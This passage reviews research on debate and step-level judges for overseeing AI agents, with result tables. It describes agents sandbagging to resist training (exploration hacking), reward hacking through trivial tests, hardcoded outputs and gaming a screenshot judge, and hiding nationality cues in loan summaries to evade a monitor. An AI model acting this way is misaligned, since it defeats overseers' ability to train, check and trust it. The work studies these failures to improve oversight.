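With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top solution has an 18% chance of being selected, and the selected solution has an 89% chance of being among the ten best. A larger number of draws, n, therefore represents heavier training. Reversing the ranking in the same formula selects the critiques that hurt a solution most. This lets researchers optimise the agent and the critic separately, which is difficult in real training.

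The study used 28 problems, which were a mix of programming tasks, visual puzzles and proofs for the computer proof checker Lean. Without a critic, choosing the programs that the judge scored highest made the agent's answers less accurate, even though they won more often. Adding a critique reversed this for programs and reduced judge hacking on proofs. A rebuttal further raised accuracy on programs and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Giving the agent an equally large budget for its own reasoning worked worse than debate on programs and puzzles, but better on proofs.

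Optimising the critic made almost no difference on average. The invented scores below show how this can happen when a judge compares two proposals for the login service.

| Proposal | No critique | Average critique | Strongest critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed cache | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Database index | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

An average critique is enough for the index to score higher. The strongest critique lowers both scores but does not change their order, so the agent would learn to make the same choice. In a follow-up analysis, one participant found that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques brought a large benefit, and that selecting the most damaging critique added little except on programs with a rebuttal.

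On some problems a stronger critic did help, mainly by finding an input on which a program failed. One program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a network. For a centre point with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. A weak critic tried this case, also got 6, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. A stronger critic said the correct answer was 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, so the stronger critic had found an input that exposes the error, but the judge missed that the critic's own arithmetic was also wrong.

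### Whether the critic has to keep learning

Arcadia's result suggests that a developer could simplify training by using a fixed critic, which would take up none of the training batch and couldn't learn to bluff. However, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that fixed critics did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic has to train together with the agent.

The amount of optimisation probably explains part of the disagreement. Picking the best of ten or twenty samples can only find answers that the model already gives fairly often. Reinforcement learning can make a rare trick common and carry it from one problem to the next. An agent that impersonates its judge on nearly every problem has learned a trick that Arcadia's method could not reveal and that a fixed critic can't adapt to.

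The two methods also use critiques differently. Arcadia's calculation scores each solution against a pool of 50 critiques, so one poor critique has little influence. In Kenton and colleagues' training, each solution received only one critique, and the judge's eight votes could not make up for a bad one. A fixed critic might do better in training if the developer averaged the judge's verdicts over several critiques, though this would take more computation.

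The critics may also have differed in quality, which mattered in the labelling debates of Elasky and colleagues as well. Sonnet 4.6 was considerably stronger than the judge it advised, and a critic can point to a particular input on which a program fails. Kenton and colleagues give few details of their fixed critics and report the comparison only as a preliminary result.

Neither finding is conclusive. Arcadia's estimates become noisier as the critic improves, because they depend on fewer samples, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. Its debaters also had no private reasoning, so a critic would sometimes raise several false objections before reaching a real flaw, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it. Comparing two long training runs with the same critic model, fixed in one and learning in the other, would be more informative than either result.

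### Agents that underperform on purpose

An agent could deliberately preserve a habit by never trying the alternative, so that training never reinforces the alternative. Researchers call this exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), researchers built models to underperform deliberately, and the models resisted reinforcement learning intended to bring out their abilities. The experiments did not involve debate.

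Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to debate in *Exploration Hacking in AI Debate*. They first trained a small critic to accept any claim about health but remain critical on other subjects. The critic then judged the answers of a fixed model that lied half the time. The researchers used only questions that the critic could answer correctly on its own, so it had the knowledge to catch every lie. The critic caught 56% of the lies about health before the initial training and 8% after it.

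Reinforcement learning then rewarded the critic for correct verdicts, using judges of varying quality. When the critic accepted a lie about health, a judge of strength c withheld the reward with probability c and otherwise paid it in full. Catching the lie always earned 1, while accepting it earned 1 − c on average, so the advantage of honesty was

1 − (1 − c) = c

With c = 0.1, the critic had only a tenth of a point to gain from changing its behaviour. With weaker judges, it lagged further behind a critic that had never learned to accept such claims. Even with a perfect judge, it improved slowly. After 6,380 training steps, it caught 74% of the lies and was still improving, whereas the comparison critic had levelled off near 90% much earlier.

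Real language models did slightly worse as judges than artificial judges that caught the same share of lies. Brown and colleagues suggest that a real judge may miss the same questions every time, which would let the critic keep its habit on those questions. They did not test this explanation directly, but they report that an evaluator with a fixed set of blind spots also slowed the critic's recovery.

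In a second experiment, both debaters were copies of a Qwen3-30B model that the researchers had trained to give wrong answers on all subjects. During reinforcement learning, the researchers prompted the copies to keep underperforming on health questions by always choosing answer A, and to answer questions on other subjects normally. Accuracy recovered well on the other subjects but much more slowly on health, where longer debates slowed recovery further.

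Accuracy recovered more slowly on health questions because what the debaters learned from other subjects no longer carried over. Without the prompt, training on other subjects alone improved the health answers almost as much as training on health itself. With the prompt, it barely improved them. Only about 14% of the training questions concerned health, so the debaters had few chances to learn. When the researchers raised that share to half, accuracy recovered at the same rate on both kinds of question. Collusion does not seem to explain the slower recovery, since the debaters agreed with each other less often on health questions than on others. They were also bad at underperforming, and the judges usually penalised them for it.

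This helps explain why Kenton and colleagues' agent abandoned its misleading instruction so readily, since that instruction applied to every problem. A coding agent that underperforms only on changes to access control would be closer to the health experiment. Training that agent on thousands of debates about page speed might teach it very little about handling revoked sessions.

In a companion post, Brown and colleagues divide the removal of a bad habit into five stages. Training has to include situations that bring out the habit, the model has to depart from it sometimes, the departure has to change the reward, the reward has to change the model, and the change has to carry over to new situations. Debating each action separately could help the reward change the model, because each action would get its own reward instead of a hundred actions sharing one at the end. It would not by itself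 help lessons about one kind of action carry over to another. Training more often on the affected subject worked in the health experiment, but Brown and colleagues don't consider it a realistic fix, because a developer would have to know in advance where the agent was holding back.

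## Debate as a way to label answers without training

A reward based on debate has to be accurate for the answers a model gives at the start of training and stay accurate as the model learns what the judge will accept. A training run tests both requirements at once. To test only the first, researchers can keep all the models fixed, collect answers they know to be right or wrong, and see whether a critic helps the judge tell which are right.

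These labelling experiments take little compute and are easy to repeat, but they can overstate or understate how useful a critic would be during training. A critic that helps the judge at first may learn to bluff once it is rewarded for winning. Debate may also become valuable later even if the critic adds little at first, as in the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, where debate mattered most after accuracy had peaked.

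### Judges who had not read the text

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, the set of questions about long passages that Guan and Hou later used for prover–estimator debate. In 2022, researchers asked skilled writers to argue for competing answers and showed the arguments to people who did not have the time, about 20 minutes, to read the passage. One round of arguments did not make these judges more accurate, and *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* reports that a second round did not either.

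*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had more success with competitive debaters from New York University. The judge could not see the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and the judge knew the quotations were genuine. Judges did better with debate than with regular consultancy, where the consultant's assigned answer was wrong half the time. In 52% of the mistakes under consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent largely solves that problem by quoting the evidence. The most common reasons for mistakes after a debate were that the honest debater had used the evidence poorly (46% of mistakes) and that the judge had missed a clear argument (38%).

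In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters were language models. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% for a simple baseline, and model judges answered 76% correctly, compared with 48%. The comparison with consultancy is less convincing for the model judge, which accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

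It is unclear how much the debaters' replies to each other contributed to the benefit. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% with two consultants who had not seen each other's speeches, and 77% with a debate. So seven of the nine percentage points came from having evidence for both sides, and only two from letting the sides respond to each other.

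In all these studies, the debaters' main advantage was that they had read the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also tested tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge was a weaker model but had the same information as the debaters. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. This suggests that much of the earlier gain came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping it reason about that evidence.

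People may benefit more than models from debate when there is no hidden text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known developments in science and technology. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single consultant did not help. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

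The same study tried panels of judges. Voting weighted by confidence raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining verdicts reliably improved the models' accuracy. When similar models discussed a case, an outnumbered judge switched to the majority verdict more often when it was right than when it was wrong. A developer who wants several model verdicts on a merge would therefore probably do better to collect them separately.

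### When the judge can see the whole answer

Elasky and colleagues tested a setting closer to a pull request. A stronger model wrote an answer, and a weaker model from the same family judged it, seeing both the problem and the full answer. The critic could agree or disagree. The tasks were 976 programming competition problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid. Hidden tests or a hidden grid determined which answers were right.

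Plain accuracy is a poor measure here, because most of the programs were correct and a judge can score well by accepting nearly everything. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 instead. For right answers, let precision P be the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall R the share of right answers that the judge accepts. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The same calculation for wrong answers uses the share of rejected answers that are wrong and the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 60.8% of answers are right and the judge accepts them all, its accuracy is 60.8% but its macro-F1 is only 0.38, because its score for wrong answers is 0.

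The following figures show the critic's effect on the programming problems for one pairing, with the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model as debater and the 35-billion-parameter version as judge. They are calculated from the published error rates and scaled to 100 programs.

| What the judge saw | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
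| The program alone | 69.0 | 4.7 | 17.0 | 9.3 | 0.66 |
| The program and its author's defence (consultancy) | 70.2 | 3.5 | 16.0 | 10.3 | 0.69 |
| A debate | 70.3 | 3.4 | 8.7 | 17.6 | 0.83 |

The judge accepted about 61% of the wrong programs with consultancy and about 33% with debate. With debate, it still accepted 95% of the right ones. The earlier invented example, in which a critic cut acceptance of bad actions from 60% to 25%, was only slightly optimistic for this pairing.

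Debate beat consultancy by 14 points of macro-F1 here. It also beat consultancy by 14 points when Gemini 3.1 Pro debated and Gemini 3 Flash judged on the puzzles, and by 16 points when Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged. Debate made no measurable difference for two other pairings on the programming problems, although the experiment could have missed gains smaller than three to five points.

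*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later added olympiad-style mathematics. The table gives macro-F1 for all eight combinations of task and models.

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
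| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

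Debate did significantly better than consultancy in five of the eight rows, but on mathematics this comparison overstates its benefit, because letting the proposer defend its answer made all three judges worse. For gpt-oss, debate only returned the judge to its performance with the answer alone. For a developer deciding whether to add a critic to a judge, the relevant comparison is between debate and the answer alone. By that measure, debate clearly helped in three rows and helped modestly in a fourth. The harm from the proposer's defence is another reason not to let a coding agent argue at length for its own merge.

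Julian Michael, who worked on the earlier experiments with human debaters, objected that F1 can favour a judge just because it divides its verdicts more evenly. Judges accept more answers under consultancy, so debate might score higher even if both sets of verdicts were random. Elasky and colleagues responded with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Any judge that guesses scores 50% on this measure. Balanced accuracy rose by 13 to 14 points in the three strongest rows and by about 6 points for the two mathematics pairings that improved.

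Balanced accuracy is also easier to connect to training. When it changes, the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers changes by exactly twice as much, and that gap determines how strongly the reward favours good work. In the three strongest rows, the critic therefore widened the gap by 26 to 29 points.

### A critic that knows more than the judge

Debate succeeded when the critic could classify answers better than the judge could with no help. In the two pairings that gained nothing, critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the critic could give the judge little help. The difference between success and failure was not explained by checking an answer being easier than producing one, because the debater was better at judging answers than at finding them in every pairing on code and logic, including those where debate failed.

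Results with a different judge support this explanation. When the larger Qwen model judged the same programming debates, it scored 0.80 from the answer alone, compared with 0.66 for the original judge. After a debate it scored 0.84, about the same as the original judge. The advantage of debate over consultancy shrank from 14 points to about 3. Using two independent consultants instead of one did not close the original gap, so extra computation alone does not explain the benefit of debate.

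The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example. A simpler prompt improved the smaller Qwen judge's verdicts under consultancy and cut debate's advantage to 7 points. It also made the gpt-oss judge worse in every format, partly because the software could read fewer of its verdicts.

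In the three strongest rows, a judge who saw the critic's opinion scored within three points of the critic. If debate only raises the judge to the critic's level, a developer might as well let the critic decide, unless the critic may be untrustworthy and the judge can notice when it is wrong. The judges showed little sign of being able to do this. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Part of the difference arises because critics make their mistakes on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues think the judges were probably just accepting the critic's opinion much of the time.

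Michael also remarked that when the critic is free to agree, the method looks more like a grader with extra help than adversarial debate. This hardly matters for measuring accuracy today, but it matters a great deal for training, where the critic may have reasons to mislead. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, go further towards cooperation because they worry that debaters learn to persuade the judge instead of informing it.

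### A judge that checks the objection

A better critic is useful only if the judge examines what it says. One programming problem asked for a tree, a branching structure that starts from a single root, with n nodes. The size of a node's subtree is the number of nodes at or below it, and the sizes had to add up to a given total s. The proposer's program treated the request as impossible only if s was less than n. That was too lenient. The smallest total comes from attaching every other node directly to the root, which gives

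n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1

Without a critic, the judge traced the three examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, then accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge derived it independently and tried n = 3 and s = 3, where the total must be at least 5. It rejected the program, which passed only four of its ten hidden tests.

In another case, the critic found a real bug, but the judge dismissed it. The program printed 4 when its input n was 0, but the correct output was 1. The critic pointed out the failure on this input, although it misreported the program's output as 0. The judge replied with a table in which it claimed that the code had a special rule for n = 0 and printed 1. Tracing three lines of code would have shown that no such rule existed. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

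Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. In the three strongest rows, judges did so in at least 91% of the reviewed cases after a debate. The gpt-oss judge checked the programs in 82% of cases after consultancy but 31% after a debate, and the smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. With a critic present, these two judges tended to summarise what each side had said.

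These rates come from a single model reviewer, and no human checked its labels. They are also hard to reconcile with the evidence of rubber-stamping, since the larger Qwen pairing had a checking rate of 98%. A judge can probably work through an example and still reach the conclusion the critic suggested. On code and logic, the judge had also stopped checking wherever the critic had no advantage, and five pairings are too few to tell which weakness mattered more.

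Judges and critics can also make mistakes when they check an answer. In one debate, the proposer and the critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the judge rejected it. The judge claimed that one line would overwrite the wrong entry in a list, although the line above it prevented this. On the programming problems, 3% to 11% of critics' decisions were objections to correct programs. One critic left out a line that updated a counter when it traced a program, and repeated the same trace after the proposer pointed out the error.

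### One critique was usually enough

In the three strongest rows, removing every speech after the critic's opening left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. For the weakest pairing on mathematics, the full debate scored five points lower than a single critique. These results agree with the earlier finding that seeing both sides mattered more than hearing them answer each other. They are also compatible with the finding that a rebuttal helped a weakened judge in training, where both sides had learned to use their turns better.

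A single critique also uses far fewer tokens than a full debate. With the large Qwen debater on code, judging an existing answer took about 21,000 tokens per problem. Adding one critique raised this to 31,000, and a full debate took 60,000. For a coding agent that proposes dozens of actions per task, a single critique would be the sensible place to start.

### When the answer key is wrong

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako also reported unfavourable results. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges did at least as well when they saw only the answers. Judges tended to endorse a plausible argument when both debaters were wrong.

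Part of this failure came from the tests. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges had endorsed 90% of the supposedly wrong programs after a debate and 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues later had models review the whole set, and the models flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. One task asked for a series of dates from a start date to an end date, inclusive. For 1 to 10 January that means ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten and the judge agreed with them, so the test marked all three wrong.

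The same could happen at the login service. If the company measures its judge against tests that run on one server, a critic who brings up the other three servers will look wrong. The effect is worse if the company also uses those tests to reward the critic, because the critic then gains by predicting the test results instead of saying whether the change is good.

### What the judge of an action can see and check

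As in the programming problems, the judge of the merge can read every changed line. But the number of servers is written in the deployment settings, which the agent may have read thirty steps earlier. The judge could look them up, just as the judges in the first QuALITY experiments could in principle have read the passage, but may not have time. A critic who quotes the right setting would help as the debaters with the hidden stories did, provided that software confirms the quotation. For long trajectories, debate may therefore restore some of the gains that disappeared when researchers gave the judge everything.

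Being able to check a few facts does not always help a judge. The forum post *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes experiments on debates between an honest and a dishonest model. For example, a judge at the login service might confirm that a certain line clears the cache and then believe everything else the advocate says.

The judge also needs a claim small enough to check, such as "A revocation on server 2 leaves the old result on server 1", which it can trace through the code. A free-form debate doesn't require the critic to choose an objection like this. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines that format. A developer could instead give the judge a list of narrower questions, such as whether a revocation reaches every server and whether the company can undo the merge within a minute.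 Elasky and colleagues suggest something similar for mathematics. They found that models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps, so exposing a bad step didn't show that the answer was wrong.

Like the mathematics problems used in training, these tasks had no later steps for the judge to consider. A critic may be much better than the judge at spotting a bug but no better at predicting how the rest of a task will go.

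### Auditing the critic and the judge before use

Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before anyone relies on debate for a new kind of task. For the coding agent, it could go as follows:

1. Collect past pull requests that the company knows to be good or bad.
2. Ask the judge to accept or reject each one without a critic, and ask the critic whether it agrees with each one. Continue only if the critic is clearly better at telling them apart.
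3. Hold short debates on the same pull requests and read the transcripts, to see whether the judge traces the critic's objections through the code or merely repeats them.

If the critic has no advantage or the judge does not check, longer debates are unlikely to help, but a better critic, a different judge or a new prompt might.

The company can use later outages to decide which past merges were bad. This doesn't undermine myopic optimisation, because the company uses the outcomes only to evaluate the judge, never to compute the agent's reward. But the sample has to be fairly large. With 25 bad pull requests, an acceptance rate of 33% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Even with 120 puzzles, the 14-point gain for the Gemini pairing had a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 23 points.

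An audit also covers only the proposals in its sample, so the company would have to repeat it on new proposals as the agent learns from the verdicts.

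## Evidence from agents judged step by step

Most of an agent's actions come partway through a task, whereas the labelling experiments used finished answers. Several teams have tested judgments of individual steps, but nearly always with a single judge or critic. Their results help show whether step rewards can work, but not what a debate would add.

### Three tests of myopic optimisation

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small environments, each designed so that an agent could cheat by combining several steps. They trained some agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and others with MONA, using the same rewards for both. A single fixed overseer scored the steps, and nobody argued for or against them.

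In the first environment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote the code. The reward for the code was mainly the share of those tests that it passed. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The agent could therefore write ten correct tests that all expected the same output, lose no reward for the tests, and pass them all with code that always returned that output.

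With ordinary reinforcement learning, agents learned to write tests that were correct but too simple. They earned more reward than the MONA agents, but their code did worse on a separate set of thorough tests. The comparison used ten training runs for each method. The MONA agents also tried writing overly simple tests during training, but avoided it because it brought them no extra reward.

The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers had to tell it to act as a "bad programmer" and write incorrect solutions, which left room for training to improve it. They believe this instruction subtly affected what the agents explored and learned.

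The same environment also allows a single-step hack, which MONA can't prevent. At the second step, the agent can write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected output without solving the problem. A critic should find this easy to expose by quoting the list of special cases or naming one input that isn't on it. Farquhar and colleagues did not add a critic, so their experiments don't test whether one would catch single-step hacks.

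The second environment was the loan task, in which the agent could gain by hiding clues to nationality in its summary. Each correct decision earned 1 and each wrong one −1. An agent that ignored nationality could be right at most 70% of the time, for an average reward of

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

MONA agents reached roughly this level. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it, although a monitor that penalised any reference to nationality found almost none in their summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agents' rewards fell sharply but the MONA agents' did not, so only the ordinary agents had been using nationality.

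They had hidden it in the tone of the summary. One applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary praised her finances when the application described her as Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when it described her as English. A critic reading only one of these summaries might object to a phrase, but could hardly show that the tone depended on nationality, because that requires comparing the two versions.

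The third environment was the grid world where an agent can block a camera and score twice. It allowed up to 50 moves, compared with two steps in the language-model tasks. The approval came from a computed plan for doing the task properly, so it was perfect unless the researchers added noise. Without any approval, the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task, but it avoided cheating better than an agent with very noisy approval. Sufficiently noisy debate verdicts could therefore be worse for safety than no approval, even while they help the agent complete tasks.

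### Approval from a learned model

A real overseer would not have a perfect plan to compare actions with. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), which also did not use debate, replaced the computed approval in the grid world with a learned model. One classifier estimated the chance that a move was part of intended behaviour, another the chance that it was part of cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates.

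| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, not from new training runs. The third row comes from a run of only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath ran most set-ups only once.

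The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Longer training might have made the agent competent or brought the cheating back. The second classifier also has to learn what cheating looks like, which is possible only if somebody has already recognised the hack, so this approach loses MONA's advantage against unnoticed hacks.

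### What to ask the judge, and when

Liu and colleagues also used a single judge, which never changed during training. They ran the comparison of questions described earlier in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a heated mug on a table. The judge saw the entire trajectory except any statement of the outcome. The table gives the average scores, between 0 and 1, from a commercial model called JEV on 462 recorded trajectories.

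| Question | Action that completed a subgoal | Other action | Action that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the task succeed? | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Did this action help? | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

The first question distinguishes poorly between actions because the judge gives the same answer at every step once it can see how the task went. Five other models showed the same pattern.

The judge did much better on the second question when it had the later steps. In one trajectory, the agent put a cold mug in a cabinet, took it out again, heated it in the microwave and put it back. Given only what came before each action, JEV scored putting the cold mug away at 0.79 and opening the microwave at 0.20. Given the whole trajectory, it scored them at 0.60 and 0.76. A reward based on the first pair of scores would have favoured the mistake over the step that fixed it.

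Liu and colleagues then used JEV's scores to train a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters in ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

| Judge's question | What the judge saw | Success on ALFWorld | Success on WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge, outcome reward only | – | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Will the task succeed? | Up to the action | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Did this action help? | Up to the action | 78.3% | 66.6% |
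| Will the task succeed? | Whole trajectory | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Did this action help? | Whole trajectory | 82.9% | 71.4% |

The best combination scores an action using what happened afterwards, which MONA rules out. Hiding later events from the judge lowered performance by about four to five percentage points. That seems a modest loss, since the judge's scores still led to much better results than the outcome reward alone. The figures in the first row come from an earlier paper, so comparisons among the other four rows are more reliable.

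None of these runs used myopic training. Each score counted only towards the action it rated, but Liu and colleagues added it to an outcome reward that every action in the trajectory shared. The outcome reward may have protected the agent from learning merely to impress the judge, and a strictly myopic agent would not receive it.

JEV completed only 42.9% of the ALFWorld tasks when it chose the actions itself, so a judge does not have to be good at a task to teach it. Its own failures resembled its mistakes as a judge without hindsight. Liu and colleagues collected 116 situations in which the agent stood at the destination with an object that it still had to clean, heat or cool. JEV gave a probability of 63.8% to putting the object down and only 14.6% to the steps that had to come first. When the researchers removed the destination from the goal, the probability of those steps rose to 77.6%.

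JEV therefore had the knowledge it needed, but the easier part of the task distracted it. Reminding the six models to consider dependencies between requirements changed their success rates by only −2.8 to +5.2 percentage points. Several improved more when given a worked example about heating a mug first. If the same is true of judges, a critic who speaks before the action would have to name the missing step. At the login service, "check the order of your changes" would probably achieve little, but "the cache must not go live until revocations reach all four servers" might change the verdict.

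### Finding the bad steps in a long task

Household tasks in text are shorter and tidier than the work of a computer-use agent, which clicks and types in ordinary software and produces a long series of screenshots. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for such agents made up of four cooperating roles. Two roles turn the screenshots into a written timeline of what the agent clicked and what changed. The third reads the timeline and asks questions, and the fourth answers each question by looking at a single screenshot. The third role then scores the whole task and classifies every step. No role argues for or against the agent, so the system is a single judge rather than a debate.

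To measure its accuracy, Wan and colleagues had people label 5,634 steps from 278 tasks as correct or incorrect. Only about 500 were incorrect, so a judge that approved every step would be right about 91% of the time. They therefore reported how well each judge found the errors.

| Models in the judge | Errors found | Flagged steps that were errors | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model with 9 billion parameters | 33.1% | 44.5% | 38.0 |
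| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash | 43.0% | 48.7% | 45.7 |

The smaller judge thus accepted about 67% of the bad steps and, by calculation from these figures, about 96% of the good ones, a gap of 29 percentage points. The Qwen judge that Elasky and colleagues tested on programs had nearly the same gap when it judged without a critic. Debate more than doubled that judge's gap, but a critic might not help as much with screenshots, which are very different from programs. Wan and colleagues also chose tasks whose outcomes were hard for their own system to judge, so accuracy on ordinary tasks may be higher.

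Removing the question-and-answer stage lowered the larger judge's F1 score for finding bad steps from 45.7 to 38.7. In a related test, the researchers gave another judge the one screenshot that settled whether a task had succeeded, then added more screenshots from the same task. The judge's F1 score fell from 68 to 61, mainly because it accepted more failed attempts. Adding images of meaningless noise had no such effect.

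A judge that asks good questions may therefore find the decisive evidence without a critic pointing to it, which is part of what a critic offers. For the merge, such a judge could ask how many servers the deployment settings list. But the judge has to think of the question, while a critic is rewarded for finding the answer that hurts the proposal.

Wan and colleagues also trained agents on the judge's scores. Their standard reward combined the score for the whole task with the average score of its steps, and every step received the same credit. Across two models and three kinds of software, these agents succeeded on an average of 29.8% of test tasks, compared with 26.5% for agents trained on the benchmark's own automatic checks.

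The researchers then added each step's own score to its reward. Average success fell by 3.4 percentage points for one model and barely changed for the other, and the effect on individual combinations of model and software ranged from −10.0 to +10.3 points. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, saw gains from scoring individual actions. One reason for the difference may be that the judge missed two-thirds of the errors in individual steps. Every step still received credit for the whole task, so the experiment provides little evidence about myopic training.

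During training, Wan and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts on whole tasks with automatic checks. The share of attempts that passed rose by 13.7 percentage points according to the judge and 9.5 according to the checks. With CUAJudge, another judge that reads many screenshots at once, the share rose by 30.1 points according to the judge but only 5.1 according to the checks. Agents trained with CUAJudge apparently learned to pass its evaluation much faster than they learned to do the tasks.

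The automatic checks also make mistakes, so reward hacking does not explain all of the difference. On another set of tasks, a person reviewed 71 disagreements between a model judge and the checks without knowing which verdict came from which, and sided with the judge in 48.

### Critics that check single actions

Some computer-use agents have a critic that checks each action as they work. Despite the name, these critics act as judges, deciding by themselves whether an action is acceptable, and nobody defends the action. In the online experiments in *OS-Oracle* (2025), for example, the critic reads the task, the previous steps and the proposed action. If it rejects the action, the agent proposes another, up to three times. The paper presents this as a way to prevent irreversible errors. The verdict changes what the agent does next but isn't used as a reward to train it.

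Judging an action in advance is difficult. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports results on proposed actions that people had labelled as valid or invalid. Its critic correctly judged 65.6% of the actions on web pages, compared with 62.2% for the OS-Oracle critic, although OS-Oracle did better overall on a test drawn from the same sources as its training data. The newer critic is designed to flag an action only when its confidence is fairly high, so that bad advice doesn't disrupt the agent. This caution could be a drawback if the critic were used to set a reward, because the agent would receive the full reward for every bad action the critic failed to flag.

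*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) reports much higher figures for two critics on 200 steps. One judged whether an action was reasonable before the agent took it, and agreed with human experts about 89% of the time. The other compared the screenshots before and after to judge whether the action had worked, and agreed about 91% of the time. With only 200 steps, the two-point difference between them could easily be chance. Agreement of about 90% is also less impressive if most of the steps were good, as they were in Wan and colleagues' data.

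The critic in *VisCritic* (2026) can score an action before or after the agent takes it, but scoring it beforehand requires another model to predict the next screen. The paper recommends checking afterwards, when the real screen is available. If the action seems to have failed, the agent can try again or go back. This is similar to Shah's suggestion that the overseer should see an action's immediate result, and it has the same limit, because the next screen may not show the harm.

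### Two advocates and a judge on the web

Judges made of several models are common, and some include opposed roles. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes one that stages arguments between a plaintiff and a defendant to help decide legal cases. It also compares five judges from the broader agent-as-a-judge category on three benchmarks and reports uneven gains. Debates about individual steps of an agent's task seem to be rarer.

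In *ExACT*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2024) used such debates in a web agent built on GPT-4o. Before committing to an action, the agent explores several possibilities. It tries an action, looks at the resulting page, estimates the chance of success from there, and uses the estimate to decide what to explore next. In one version, the estimate is the average of 20 samples from a single prompt. In the other, one GPT-4o call argues that the current state is promising, a second argues that it isn't, and a third reads both arguments and decides, with no round of rebuttal.

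| Tasks | Success with a single judge | Success with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Classified advertisements | 40.2% | 41.0% |
| Reddit | 25.2% | 28.7% |
| Shopping | 31.9% | 32.3% |
| GitLab | 20.9% | 23.5% |

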